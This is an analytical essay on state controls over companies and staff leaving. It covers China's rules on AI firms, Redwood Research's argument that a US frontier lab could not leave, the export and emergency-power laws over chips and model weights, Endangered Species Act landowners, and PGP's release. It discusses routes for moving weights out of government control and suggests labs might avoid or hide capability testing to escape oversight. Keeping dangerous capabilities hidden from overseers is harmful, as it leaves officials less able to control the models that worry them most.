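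China's new rules on overseas investment, which took effect on July 1, cover the movement of staff as well as capital, including technical experts sent abroad and training programs run there, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). From September 15, officials could also stop citizens from leaving the country over risks to industrial and technological security, according to IANS's *China’s new ‘digital iron curtain’* (2026). *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) says this covers engineers, founders and specialists. Two men at Manus had already been stopped from leaving, though officials denied any knowledge of it, and such restrictions now had a legal basis.

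In October the government proposed to fill the gap in its export rules. The draft would restrict exports of AI models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank among the world's ten best, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). It would also cover agents that can, for example, coordinate 60 or more copies at once or use 200 or more outside tools with high reliability. A change of control to a foreign owner would count as an export, so a sale like Manus's could need permission from the start.

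Some companies did turn back. StepFun began dismantling its overseas entities, a process that could take months and bring large tax bills. Yang and Osawa report in *Moonshot AI and Other Chinese Firms Weigh Corporate Overhaul* that Moonshot and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai considered incorporating in China instead. The order against Meta can't be the whole reason, because StepFun's restructuring was under way before April 27, and Yang and Osawa trace the other two companies' plans to the securities regulator. All three seem to be acting mainly out of fear of losing a Hong Kong listing, so the government's influence depended on their wanting something from it.

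Founders who want nothing from Beijing may draw the opposite lesson. DIGITIMES reported in April that many were incorporating overseas from the first day, and that startups were moving technical staff and data centers to Singapore and the United States. KrASIA had written of Manus's 2025 move that relocating early is easier than unwinding a company later under pressure. Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI, told Semafor that Singapore-washing was never meant to be a last-minute step.

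The same order can lead some founders to leave China earlier and others to stay. Suppose a founder would lose 10 by starting a company abroad, through lost access to cheap engineers and local support. Building it in China and leaving after it succeeds would mean losing only 2, plus another 50 if Beijing reverses the sale. A founder who puts that risk at 5 percent expects to lose 4.5 by leaving late, and plans to do so. After Manus, the same founder might put the risk at 50 percent, which raises the expected loss to 27 and makes it better to start abroad or stay for good. A founder who would lose 5 by never selling to a foreign buyer would stay, while one who would lose 30 would start abroad.

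The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how many founders fall into each group. Founders who stay are also easier to see, because companies like StepFun have to make filings when they restructure, while a founder who starts in Singapore never registers a Chinese company. The September exit rules might stop some founders from leaving, but they also give talented engineers a reason to leave before officials consider their work sensitive.

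The October draft exempts technology that a company has already made public, for example by releasing it as open source. DeepSeek's V4-Pro model ranks among the world's top ten, but its weights are free to download, so 荣 expects the new limits to have no real effect on it. A Chinese lab that wanted its model out of the government's control could publish it, but would then have nothing exclusive left to sell to a company like Meta.

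## Could an American frontier lab leave the country?

Manus moved about a hundred people and no model of its own, and Beijing still decided who could buy it. An American frontier lab would have far more to move. None has announced plans to leave, but Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has argued in detail that a lab probably could not.

Redwood Research counts a lab as having left only if Washington loses its leverage over it. A lab that moved its headquarters to London but kept renting servers in Virginia would not qualify. To leave in this sense, a lab would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. Redwood argues that the president could stop the chips with export rules and the money and weights with emergency powers, without a vote in Congress. A lab that got out anyway would still depend on chips made with American technology. Redwood also expects there to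 be political support for stopping a lab from leaving, since it thinks the public would react as if Lockheed Martin had announced a move to Canada.

### What the two laws allow

The Export Administration Regulations are the Commerce Department's rules on sending goods, software and technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines "export" to include taking an item out of the United States "in any manner", so a company that ships its own chips to its own building overseas is exporting them. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. The rules cover nearly everything in the country and American-made items anywhere in the world, but most of those items can be shipped without a license. Commerce requires one only for certain items, destinations, recipients or uses.

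The Commerce Department can impose export controls on a single company by sending it a letter. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally requires, according to Lawfare. Just Security reports that Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The June controls on Anthropic's models also came by letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed that decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

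The second law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the president restrict transactions. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter requires the president to first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the country. The president can then block dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Anyone who willfully breaks such an order faces up to 20 years in prison. The president must consult Congress where possible and report to it, but does not need its approval.

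A departing lab could argue that any threat originated in San Francisco rather than abroad. The government would answer that the danger was a foreign state gaining control of the model, and Redwood expects this answer to succeed because the clause has been read broadly in the past. The government would find it easier to show a foreign interest, since almost any move involves a foreign landlord, bank or subsidiary.

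In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs. The ruling would help a departing lab very little, because the Court distinguished tariffs, which it considered taxes, from the powers to block and prohibit that the act lists. Three of the six justices in the majority also wrote that a president who claims an extraordinary power needs clear authorization from Congress, even in an emergency. A lab could make the same argument against freezing a trillion-dollar American company, but the act expressly mentions prohibiting exports.

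### Moving the lab piece by piece

| Part of the lab | What moving it would take | Who would notice | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | New sites, power, and chips that cloud companies mostly own | Everyone | Export rules |
| Weights | A file transfer | Perhaps nobody, until the model ran abroad | A Commerce letter; emergency powers, less certainly |
| Staff | Visas, homes and offices for thousands | The press, if they went together | Very little |
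| Money | Foreign banks and investors, and a way out of American contracts | Banks and regulators | Emergency powers |
| Legal seat | Votes by the board and shareholders | Everyone | Emergency powers, if a foreign company takes over the shares |
| Customers | Persuading them to buy from abroad | The customers | Emergency powers, with an exemption for information |

Redwood's argument is strongest on hardware. Smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier lab would need millions. At 5,000 chips a batch, the first million would take 200 shipments. All of them would come from data centers whose owners track their chips and would be breaking the law by helping.

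Current rules allow open shipments of chips to some countries without a license. Commerce's latest chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19 and requires a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also restores older requirements for three groups of countries, which include China and the Gulf states. Britain is in none of these groups, so a lab could probably ship chips to London lawfully until Commerce wrote to tell it otherwise.

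The same rule gives a lab a reason to keep its headquarters in the United States. For the five newly added countries, companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent do not need the license if the exporter files reports. A lab that moved both to Britain would lose that exemption for any further chips it sent to Singapore.

The lab also couldn't easily buy replacement chips from a foreign factory. Under Commerce's foreign direct product rules, American export controls can cover a chip made abroad if the plant's essential equipment is based on American technology. One version of these rules targets specific buyers. When Commerce adds a foreign company to its Entity List with a particular footnote, suppliers anywhere in the world need a license to sell it the chips covered. Commerce could list a lab that had moved its legal home to Britain, because the lab would be a foreign company.

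Redwood's claim that moving a lab's intellectual property would be illegal is weaker. For weights, that becomes true only after the government acts. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of the most advanced models, but that May Commerce told its staff not to enforce it. The rule stayed on the books, as a decision by Congress's auditors reprinted in the Congressional Record (2026) explains, until the November chip rule rescinded it. No general rule has replaced it, so a lab that copied its weights to London in December 2026 would probably not need a license unless it had received a letter requiring one.

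The legal doubts about the June order would not help such a lab much. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls it novel for Commerce to treat an AI model as an item under its jurisdiction and access to a model as an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that a foreign user who types a prompt never sees the weights or the code, so the lab may not have released anything. But handing over the weights themselves probably does count as releasing technology.

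Emergency powers are a less secure legal basis for controlling model weights than export rules are. The act exempts "information or informational materials" in any format, and at least one company that sued over the June controls has argued that Anthropic's model qualifies. If courts agreed, the president could still freeze the lab's bank accounts but might have to rely on the Commerce Department to stop the lab from sending its weights abroad.

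Before any order arrived, a lab could legally store an encrypted copy of its weights abroad, for example in London. Under the export rules, storing unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and the server is not in a country under an American arms embargo. If the Commerce Department later required a license for the weights, the lab would also need one to hand over the key, so the copy would be useful only if the lab had won in court or was ready to break the law.

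Emergency powers would do the most damage to a departing lab's finances. Redwood Research points out that nearly every major international bank wants to do business in the United States and would drop a lab that Washington had sanctioned, making it hard for the lab even to pay salaries. The lab would still owe its American suppliers, and Anthropic alone has promised them hundreds of billions of dollars.

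Moving only a lab's legal seat abroad would mostly be paperwork, and it would achieve little while the servers and bank accounts remained American. Customers could keep buying over the internet, but many would hesitate to depend on a supplier that their government was trying to cut off.

### Is blocking an exit easier than nationalizing?

The official texts support Redwood's claim that a president could stop a lab from leaving more easily than take it over. Under the emergency act, the president can confiscate property only when the United States is at war or under attack, and only from foreigners who took part in the war or attack. Freezing a lab's transactions or refusing it an export license does not change who owns it. Redwood adds that a president cannot seize private property without the consent of Congress, and that the parts of the Defense Production Act that would allow it have expired.

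But that comparison is with outright seizure. A government needs no more legal authority to use contract terms or withhold approval for new models than it would need for an exit ban. An exit ban also keeps a lab's chips and files in the country but can't make anyone work, so a government that froze a lab for long would end up with an outdated model.

Courts might overturn a ban, but probably too late to help. The appeals court took more than six months to rule on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, and it ruled for the government. Under the emergency act, officials can also show a judge classified evidence without letting the lab see it. Executives could obey the ban while they sued, which would delay the move, or defy it and risk prison if they lost.

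If Redwood is right, a government planning to merge the labs could ban them from leaving before it went to Congress. But every lab would take the ban as a sign that something was coming, and could still respond in any way that doesn't involve moving.

### Growing abroad slowly

Redwood's argument is weaker against a lab that puts more of each year's growth overseas without ever announcing a departure. American labs are already expanding abroad, for ordinary reasons as far as anyone has shown. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic took London office space for 800 people, about four times its staff there, and that OpenAI opened its first permanent British office. AI companies leased 565,000 square feet in London in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025. An executive at British Land, a property developer, told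 CNBC that talent drew the companies there.

American frontier labs' overseas operations are still small. Anthropic employed roughly 200 people in Britain in the spring, about 60 of them researchers, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI is spending about $235 million on an applied AI lab in Singapore with around 200 jobs. Anthropic opened an office there in October and signed an agreement with Singapore's government on testing models, but gave neither a budget nor a headcount (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*).

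For a lab moving abroad, computing would matter more than offices. *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centers, was in talks with Anthropic over a $45 billion contract. That would be less than a tenth of what Anthropic has committed to spend with its cloud suppliers, and a British supplier's data centers need not be in Britain.

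Foreign data centers would also put copies of the weights abroad. Tech Policy Press explains that OpenAI and Anthropic typically run their models on servers in the United States, so foreign customers can use the models without the weights leaving the country. To serve customers from a data center in Britain, a lab would have to keep a copy of the weights there.

The law currently does little to prevent this drift. According to Redwood, the Biden administration's rule, which is no longer in force, would have required companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States. The November rule even makes it easier for American-headquartered companies than for foreign ones to build in places like Singapore. But everything a lab builds this way still belongs to an American company, which has to obey American orders about it. Moving gradually would give a lab somewhere to go,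 but it would still have to break with Washington at some point to be free of American control.

### A friendly host

After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, British officials drew up proposals for the company that ranged from a bigger London office to listing its shares in both countries, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. The mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Dario Amodei, inviting the company to move to the city. A person familiar with the government's plans called the dual listing "the dream", which suggests that ministers did not expect Anthropic to move its headquarters to Britain.

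Britain's friendship with Washington did not get it an exemption from the June controls, which cut off British users of Anthropic's models. When the British government asked for one, the Americans said there was "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). Britain could not insist, because it had no copy of the models.

A host country that already had a lab's weights and researchers would be in a stronger position, but it would still need American chips and access to American banks. Redwood lists earlier cases in which Washington pressured its allies, including threats to make them enforce chip controls against China and sanctions that forced European companies to comply with its Iran policy. The November rule sets penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system.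 The rule is meant to keep chips from reaching China, but Washington could threaten a country that sheltered a lab that had left the US with the same measures.

A powerful enough model might change that balance and let a host country ignore the threats. But Washington would guard a lab with such a model more closely than any other, so the lab would have to leave before it had much to offer a host.

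### Staff who leave without the company

Researchers can leave the country even if their employer can't. The emergency act does not let the president block ordinary travel or related payments, and the United States has no equivalent of China's September rules for stopping technical experts at the border. Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French lab Mistral, and the US government did not object.

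Export rules apply to what departing staff pass on. The Commerce Department counts conversation as a way of releasing technology, so an American who explained a license-controlled method to colleagues in Paris would be exporting it. This would be difficult to prove. An order that treated foreign employees' access to the weights as an export could backfire, because a researcher locked out of the weights in San Francisco would have more reason to take a job elsewhere.

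Redwood doubts that the knowledge in people's heads would be enough to compete with the labs they left. But jhallard thinks a handful of researchers separates a leading lab from a middling one. Both could be right if those researchers also need a lot of computing power, which a new employer abroad might not have. In that case, a few departures a month would reduce the United States' lead without creating a rival. If hundreds of people resigned together, officials would notice and probably look for new legal powers to stop the rest from leaving.

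### Threatening to leave

A lab can also try to win concessions by threatening to leave, and Redwood Research notes that AI companies have done this before to head off regulation. In May 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would stop operating there if it could not comply. Within days he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the act the next year, with duties for the makers of general-purpose models, and OpenAI stayed. OpenAI had also been lobbying over the text, so it is hard to judge how much effect the threat had.

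In 2024 OpenAI told the sponsor of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. OpenAI was predicting what other people would do more than threatening to leave. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His main objection was that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used. California passed a narrower safety law a year later, and the labs are still in the state.

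In both cases, the company could have carried out its threat, because the EU could not make OpenAI serve Europeans and no US state can stop a company from moving to Texas. The federal government, however, can respond to a threat to leave by blocking the move.

Suppose a lab's owners expect a payoff of 30 if the government merges it with its rivals, 60 if they escape cleanly, and 10 if they try to leave and fail. Leaving makes sense only if the chance of success is above 40 percent, because 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30. Officials who have read the same laws as Redwood would put the chance well below that and dismiss the threat. They might also treat it as a reason to act sooner.

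Foreign growth makes an attempt to leave more attractive, even if the lab never gets away completely. If the lab already had enough staff and computing power in London that a failed attempt would leave its owners with 25 instead of 10, the attempt would be worthwhile for them whenever its chance of success was above about 14 percent. Officials planning a merger would have to take the London office into account even if the lab had opened it only to hire people.

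## American landowners and the Endangered Species Act

There are only a few oil companies and AI labs, so it is hard to tell what any of them would have done without a threat. There are far more American forest owners, and surveys record when they cut their trees and how close the protected birds were, so economists can compare owners who faced a high risk of restriction with similar owners who faced almost none. These owners feared losing the use of their land rather than the land itself, but for someone who keeps a forest for its timber, the two losses are similar.

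### A rule that applies once the bird arrives

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids anyone to "take" an endangered animal, which includes harming one. According to the Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026), the Fish and Wildlife Service defined harm in 1975 to include damage to an animal's habitat. The Supreme Court upheld a narrower version of that definition in 1995, and it stayed in force until September 2026. A landowner who broke the rule risked a fine of up to $50,000 and a year in prison for each violation. The government did not compensate owners for the lost use of their land.

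The restriction depended on whether the animal was there. An owner with a protected bird in the forest could not log freely, but a neighbor with identical trees could cut them all unless a protected bird moved in.

The red-cockaded woodpecker, which lives in the pine forests of the Southeast, gave landowners reason to worry about the act. It usually nests in pines more than 70 years old, feeds in trees from about 30, and may travel 15 miles to find a new home. Guidelines from 1985 required private owners to keep between 60 and 300 acres of pine for each colony, or family group. An owner who cuts the trees before they are old enough for nesting will never have a colony. A 1996 developers' guide from the National Association of Home Builders called this the "scorched earth" technique and said it gave the highest assurance of avoiding trouble with the act.

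The best-known case is Ben Cone's. In 1991 he wanted to log part of his land in North Carolina and found 29 woodpeckers in 12 colonies there, according to the North Carolina History Project's *Ben Cone, Jr., and the Endangered Species Act*. The Service stopped him from logging about 1,500 of his 7,200 acres, and a consultant valued the timber on those acres at $2 million. Cone began clear-cutting the land he could still use and shortened his cutting cycle from 80 years to 40.

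*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) models this choice. Cutting reduces the chance of restriction to zero, so by the inequality in the first section, an owner cuts early whenever *pL* > *C*. Here *p* is the chance that birds settle on the land multiplied by the chance that the Service finds them. One estimate puts *L* at $196,107 for a colony that needs 200 acres. With a 10 percent chance of restriction, the owner would cut early unless doing so cost more than about $19,600.

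Cutting early often costs landowners much less than that. Southern pine is most profitable to cut at 30 to 35 years old, so owners with older trees had usually kept them for hunting or scenery. When these owners cut sooner than they had planned, they gave up those pleasures but earned more from timber.

### What the North Carolina records show

Lueck and Michael used a Forest Service survey that visited the same randomly chosen plots in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. They studied the 1,199 private plots in the woodpecker's North Carolina range that had pine or mixed forest. Owners cut 385 of them between the two visits. To measure the risk that birds would arrive, they counted the known colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot. They then estimated how that count affected the chance that an owner would cut a plot, after allowing for the age, value and species of the trees, the quality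 of the site and the type of owner.

| Age of the trees | Chance of cutting, no colonies within 15 miles | 7 colonies | 171 colonies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 28.0% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 61.7% | 67.8% |

Having a few colonies nearby made almost no difference to whether owners cut their trees. The highest count, 171 colonies, is the average in the Sandhills, the five-county area with the most woodpeckers. It raised the chance of cutting by six or seven percentage points. Owners there also cut their trees about three years younger than owners with seven colonies nearby. Lueck and Michael doubt that everyone cut slightly sooner. The average cutting age would fall by three years if one owner in ten switched from a 70-year cycle to a 40-year one, which is roughly what Cone did.

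The extra cutting removed 5,090 to 15,144 acres of pine old enough for the birds, or at most 1.6 percent of the suitable private forest in the region. Even this loss mattered because the birds were so rare. In ideal conditions, the lost acres in the Sandhills alone could have housed 21 to 67 colonies, and private land there had held only 84 in the early 1980s.

The evidence has some weak points. The number of colonies within 5 miles had no statistically significant effect, although the nearest birds should worry an owner most. Lueck and Michael suggest that logging was already restricted on some of the closest plots, but they could not identify those plots. The colonies are concentrated in the Sandhills, so anything else that led owners there to cut early could be mistaken for an effect of the birds. The study does not measure the act's overall effect on the woodpecker, because the act also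 stopped owners who already had colonies from logging around them.

### Other studies, including some that find little

Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, used different data and found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber, and more likely to clear-cut when they did. Adler, in *Anti-Conservation Incentives*, puts the effect at 25 percent for owners who knew or believed that a colony was within a mile. Adler is a law professor and a critic of the act, but the measure is useful because it includes what owners believed.

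Adler also describes a study of the pygmy owl near Tucson, Arizona, which found that owners developed land inside the proposed critical habitat about a year earlier than similar land outside it. Officials had published the proposed map months before restrictions began, which gave owners time to act. Landowners in Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, reacted similarly in 2006. After the Service released a map of woodpecker colonies and said it would look for more habitat, the town issued 368 logging permits in eight months but few building permits.

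Owners can also respond by hiding information. After the government listed a jumping mouse in Colorado and Wyoming as threatened, many owners refused to let biologists look for it on their land. Some owners improved the mouse's habitat and others damaged it, and a survey found that the two effects roughly canceled out.

Other results are weaker. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael 1998) found that timber companies responded to the risk of woodpeckers and that other private owners did not. Lueck and Michael repeated their test in *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (2004), using a survey of 530 North Carolina owners covering 1993 to 1997, and found little sign of early cutting. The survey recorded less about the timber, which may have hidden an effect. The Service had also become more lenient by then, roughly halving the acreage it required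 for each colony. None of the 530 owners was a timber company, the group Michael had found to respond.

One result in the 2004 paper supports the theory. Some owners sell fallen pine needles as garden mulch, which they can do while woodpeckers live in the trees. A colony would cost these owners about half as much as it would cost owners who earned money only from timber. They did not cut early, and may even have waited longer when woodpeckers were nearby.

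### Safe harbor agreements

In 1995, the Fish and Wildlife Service began offering safe harbor agreements in the Sandhills to try to remove the motive for early cutting. The owner and the Service first count the woodpecker colonies already on the land, and that number becomes the baseline. The owner promises to protect those colonies and to manage the land for their benefit, for example by burning undergrowth or installing artificial nest cavities. In return, the owner may later log or build on land that additional birds have occupied, as long as the baseline number of colonies remains. An owner who starts with no woodpeckers has a baseline of zero, so birds that arrive later do not prevent logging or building.

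The Environmental Defense Fund's *Safe Harbor Program Benefitting Endangered Species And Private Landowners* also explains that many owners had cut their trees too early or refused to burn undergrowth because they feared that woodpeckers would come. Safe harbor agreements addressed this fear by promising that the owners' legal duties would not grow.

In the Sandhills, 91 owners had enrolled 48,127 acres after ten years, according to IATP, a farm-policy nonprofit. Environmental Defense Fund (2005) counted more than 325 owners and 3 million acres nationally, under agreements covering 36 species. By 2015 the national total had reached more than 600 owners and 5.2 million acres in 26 states, with the woodpecker accounting for more than 400 of those owners and almost 2.5 million acres, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Fish and Wildlife Service and Partners Celebrate 20th Anniversary*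 (2015). Owners liked the offer, but some of those who signed may never have intended to cut early.

The most careful test, *How effective is the Safe Harbor program* (Smith, Brust and colleagues, 2018), compared 30 woodpecker territories on enrolled land in the Sandhills with 25 on other private land nearby, using records from 1980 to 2014. After the program began, the estimated chance that the birds would abandon a territory rose from 6 to 20 percent on the other land and stayed close to zero on enrolled land. Enrollment did not lead the birds to raise more young. Abandonment probably differed because 87 percent of the enrolled territories got artificial cavities, compared with 68 percent of the others. Enrolled land had also lost fewer colonies before the program started, so owners whose birds were already settled may have been more willing to enroll.

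Early cutting is a problem on land that has no woodpeckers yet, but all 55 territories in the study had them at some point. Smith and colleagues write that widespread cutting of potential habitat stopped after the program began, but the paper they cite for this, Lueck and Michael (2003), uses data that end in 1990. The survey from the 1990s fits the claim, but the Service's more lenient acreage rules could explain its result equally well. The cutting in Boiling Spring Lakes took place eleven years after the first agreement, in another part of the same state. Safe harbor probably reduced early cutting, since it removed most of the reason for it, but nobody has measured by how much.

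The threat has receded. The government moved the woodpecker from endangered to threatened in 2024 (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *Reclassification of the Red-Cockaded Woodpecker From Endangered to Threatened*, 2024). Effective September 14, 2026, the Service and its marine counterpart withdrew the definition of harm, so damage to habitat no longer counts as taking an animal. Existing agreements remain valid, but an owner without birds now has little reason to cut early or sign an agreement. This may not last. Fortozo (2026), in *DOJ defends rule rescinding 'harm' definition*, reports that environmental groups and 21 attorneys general have sued, and that in October the Justice Department asked judges to rule quickly in the first four cases.

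The change also hurt people who had relied on the old rule. Commenters told the agencies that investors had spent about $483 million on habitat that developers would pay for to get permits. The agencies replied that reliance on a rule they considered unlawful deserved little or no weight. A company deciding whether to trust a government's promise would want to know whether a later administration could call the promise unlawful and give the company's reliance on it just as little weight.

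### Forests and AI labs

The woodpecker rule resembles a threat to consolidate AI labs in several ways. Owners knew which asset was at risk, as labs would. Cutting an unoccupied forest was legal, as publishing weights probably is for an American lab that has received no order against it. Both are also hard to reverse. An owner who felled 70-year-old pines in 2025 will not have such trees again until the 2090s, although the rule that made them a liability was gone within about a year.

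The comparison fails on financial incentives because early logging brings in timber income and publishing model weights does not. If only some landowners logged early when doing so cost them little or even made them money, a lab's shareholders have far less reason to publish its weights. Selling a copy of the weights to a foreign customer would be closer to early logging, because the shareholders would be paid before the government took control.

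Cutting down the trees also protected a landowner completely, since no woodpecker would settle on a bare field. A lab that published its weights, however, would still have staff and computing contracts that the government could take over.

Refusing to let biologists onto the land may be the easiest response for labs to copy. If a government said it would take over any lab whose model crossed a capability threshold, labs would have a reason not to test for that capability, or to test for it quietly. Officials would then know less about the models that worried them most.

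The number of owners also matters. A forest can survive if 7 percent more of its owners cut early, because most of the trees are still standing. But if a threat gave each of five labs an independent 7 percent chance of publishing its weights, the chance that at least one would publish would be 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30 percent. The 7 percent figure is only an illustration, and the true one is probably lower because publishing would cost shareholders money, unless an employee acts without them.

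## PGP and the release of software to get ahead of a ban

The landowners who cut their pines early removed the trees that might have brought restrictions. Someone who expects a ban on a piece of software can instead spread so many copies that a ban would no longer work. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, did this in June 1991 with PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. Companies have also given away valuable software, but usually to hurt a competitor or influence regulation. These releases look alike from outside, so to work out the motive, we have to look at what the people involved said and what they had to lose.

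### The bill that prompted PGP

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1991, an anti-crime bill in the US Senate, S. 266, included a clause that called on communications companies and equipment makers to ensure that the government could obtain the readable text of messages when the law allowed it.

The clause expressed only the "sense of Congress", a non-binding opinion. It would not have changed the wiretap laws, according to the official description that EFF, a digital-rights group, published alongside the text. Zimmermann acknowledges in *Why I Wrote PGP* that the resolution was non-binding, but writes that as real law it would have forced manufacturers to build "trap doors" into their products.

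Zimmermann's *Author's preface to the book* (1995), which introduces a printed edition of PGP, describes a race to publish before software like his became illegal. He writes that he released it for free to "preempt" the possibility that the government could suppress the technology later. According to Brookings' *How Joe Biden accidentally helped us all e-mail in private*, he had been thinking of building a business around PGP but dropped the idea. "When the Biden bill hit," he recalled, "we knew we had to change the facts on the ground."

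Zimmermann missed five mortgage payments while writing PGP. In terms of the inequality in the first section, the chance of a ban was small, but he cared about whether people could encrypt their messages. Releasing PGP for free reduced the loss from a ban rather than the chance of one, because a program already on thousands of computers would survive a ban.

The clause failed soon after the release, but PGP probably had little to do with that. Zimmermann himself credits protests by civil-liberties and industry groups. Banisar (1991), in *Crypto-conference statement*, describes a conference that two such groups and RSA Data Security held on July 10 in response to the bill, about five weeks after PGP came out. RSA opposed PGP. *Cypher Wars*, a magazine article about the dispute, reports that RSA's head, Jim Bidzos, had refused Zimmermann a free license for the patents the program needed. Bidzos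 later pressed online services and universities to remove PGP, but it was already on the internet and he could not stop it from spreading.

### How the program got out

On June 5, 1991, Zimmermann sent PGP to two friends. One posted it to Peacenet, a network used by political activists in many countries. The other posted it to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, and to bulletin boards around the United States. At Zimmermann's request, he marked the Usenet posting "US only". Zimmermann writes in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001) that he thought the label controlled where the posting went, but it was only advisory.

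Volunteers abroad soon offered to improve the program, and in September 1992 they and Zimmermann released a second version that ran on several kinds of computer and came in about ten languages. A rival standard, backed by several large companies, did not catch on. Zimmermann had learned of it a week before his release, expected it to crush PGP and briefly considered giving up.

Phil Zimmermann later admitted that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world. He writes in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021) that he could not say so during the criminal investigation because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. His statements from the early 1990s are therefore an incomplete record of his motives.

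### The investigation and the book

The ban Zimmermann had tried to get ahead of never came, but existing export rules got him into legal trouble. The State Department classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a license carried a maximum sentence of 51 months, according to Arthur's report on the case for the *Independent*. US Customs took an interest soon after the second version of PGP appeared, and federal prosecutors in San Jose investigated for about three years.

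Zimmermann and the MIT Press decided to print PGP's source code, the human-readable instructions that make up the program, as a book. The type was chosen so that anyone could scan the pages back into a computer. Zimmermann reasoned that officials would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book available in any library, and he applied for permission to export it. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, report that the government never challenged the book.

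The prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book had something to do with it. In Dubois (1996), *News Release*, Zimmermann's lawyer guessed that Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or that the government might have feared an unfavorable ruling. A court could have ruled that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Dubois also warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal.

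Printing model weights in a book, as was done with PGP's source code, would not work. The code fit in one large volume, but a trillion weights, at a thousand to a page, would fill a billion pages.

### Why the controls fell

When Zimmermann released PGP, export rules affected encryption inside the United States as well as abroad. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales overseas, and selling two versions of a product was expensive, so many sold weak encryption to everyone. From 1992 they could get quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of breaking a key, and a personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. PGP used far longer keys, and Zimmermann could ignore the rule because he had no foreign sales to lose.

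The government loosened the rules slowly. In 1996 it moved most encryption from the State Department's munitions controls to the Commerce Department. It then let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover keys, and it dropped that condition in 1998. In September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced a new policy under which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, most customers could get products of any key length after a technical review. The new rules took effect in January 2000, nearly nine years after PGP's release.

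Diffie and Landau put the internet first among the causes of the change, because online commerce needed encryption and the internet made software harder to stop at a border. Free software written by loose groups of programmers around the world had no single manufacturer for officials to hold responsible. The military also wanted to buy ordinary commercial products with good security. In 1999 a bill to relax the controls passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it, and Gore needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. By changing the rules itself, the administration avoided a law that would have removed its control over the decision.

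Court rulings also put pressure on the government, though they never settled whether its encryption controls were constitutional. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish encryption code online without a license and won in a federal district court and then on appeal. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing and got the case dismissed as moot. Officials had good reason to fear that the Supreme Court would find that the controls on source code violated the First Amendment, and loosening the rules let them avoid such a ruling.

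Commercial pressure was therefore probably the main reason the government relaxed the controls, though PGP helped. PGP showed that the rules had failed to contain strong encryption, and the abandoned prosecution suggested that the government did not want to test those rules in court. But for most of the decade the controls kept restricting what companies could sell, even though anyone could download PGP. Zimmermann credits PGP along with public outcry and industry pressure. Diffie and Landau, who worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems, give industry a larger role. Both accounts favor their writers' own side, but the timing fits Diffie and Landau's better.

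Releasing PGP achieved the narrower aim of keeping the program available, but it did not stop Congress from requiring phone companies to build in wiretapping access in 1994. Identifiable companies owned the phone networks and had to obey the law, whereas PGP ran on its users' own computers.

### Netscape gives away its browser

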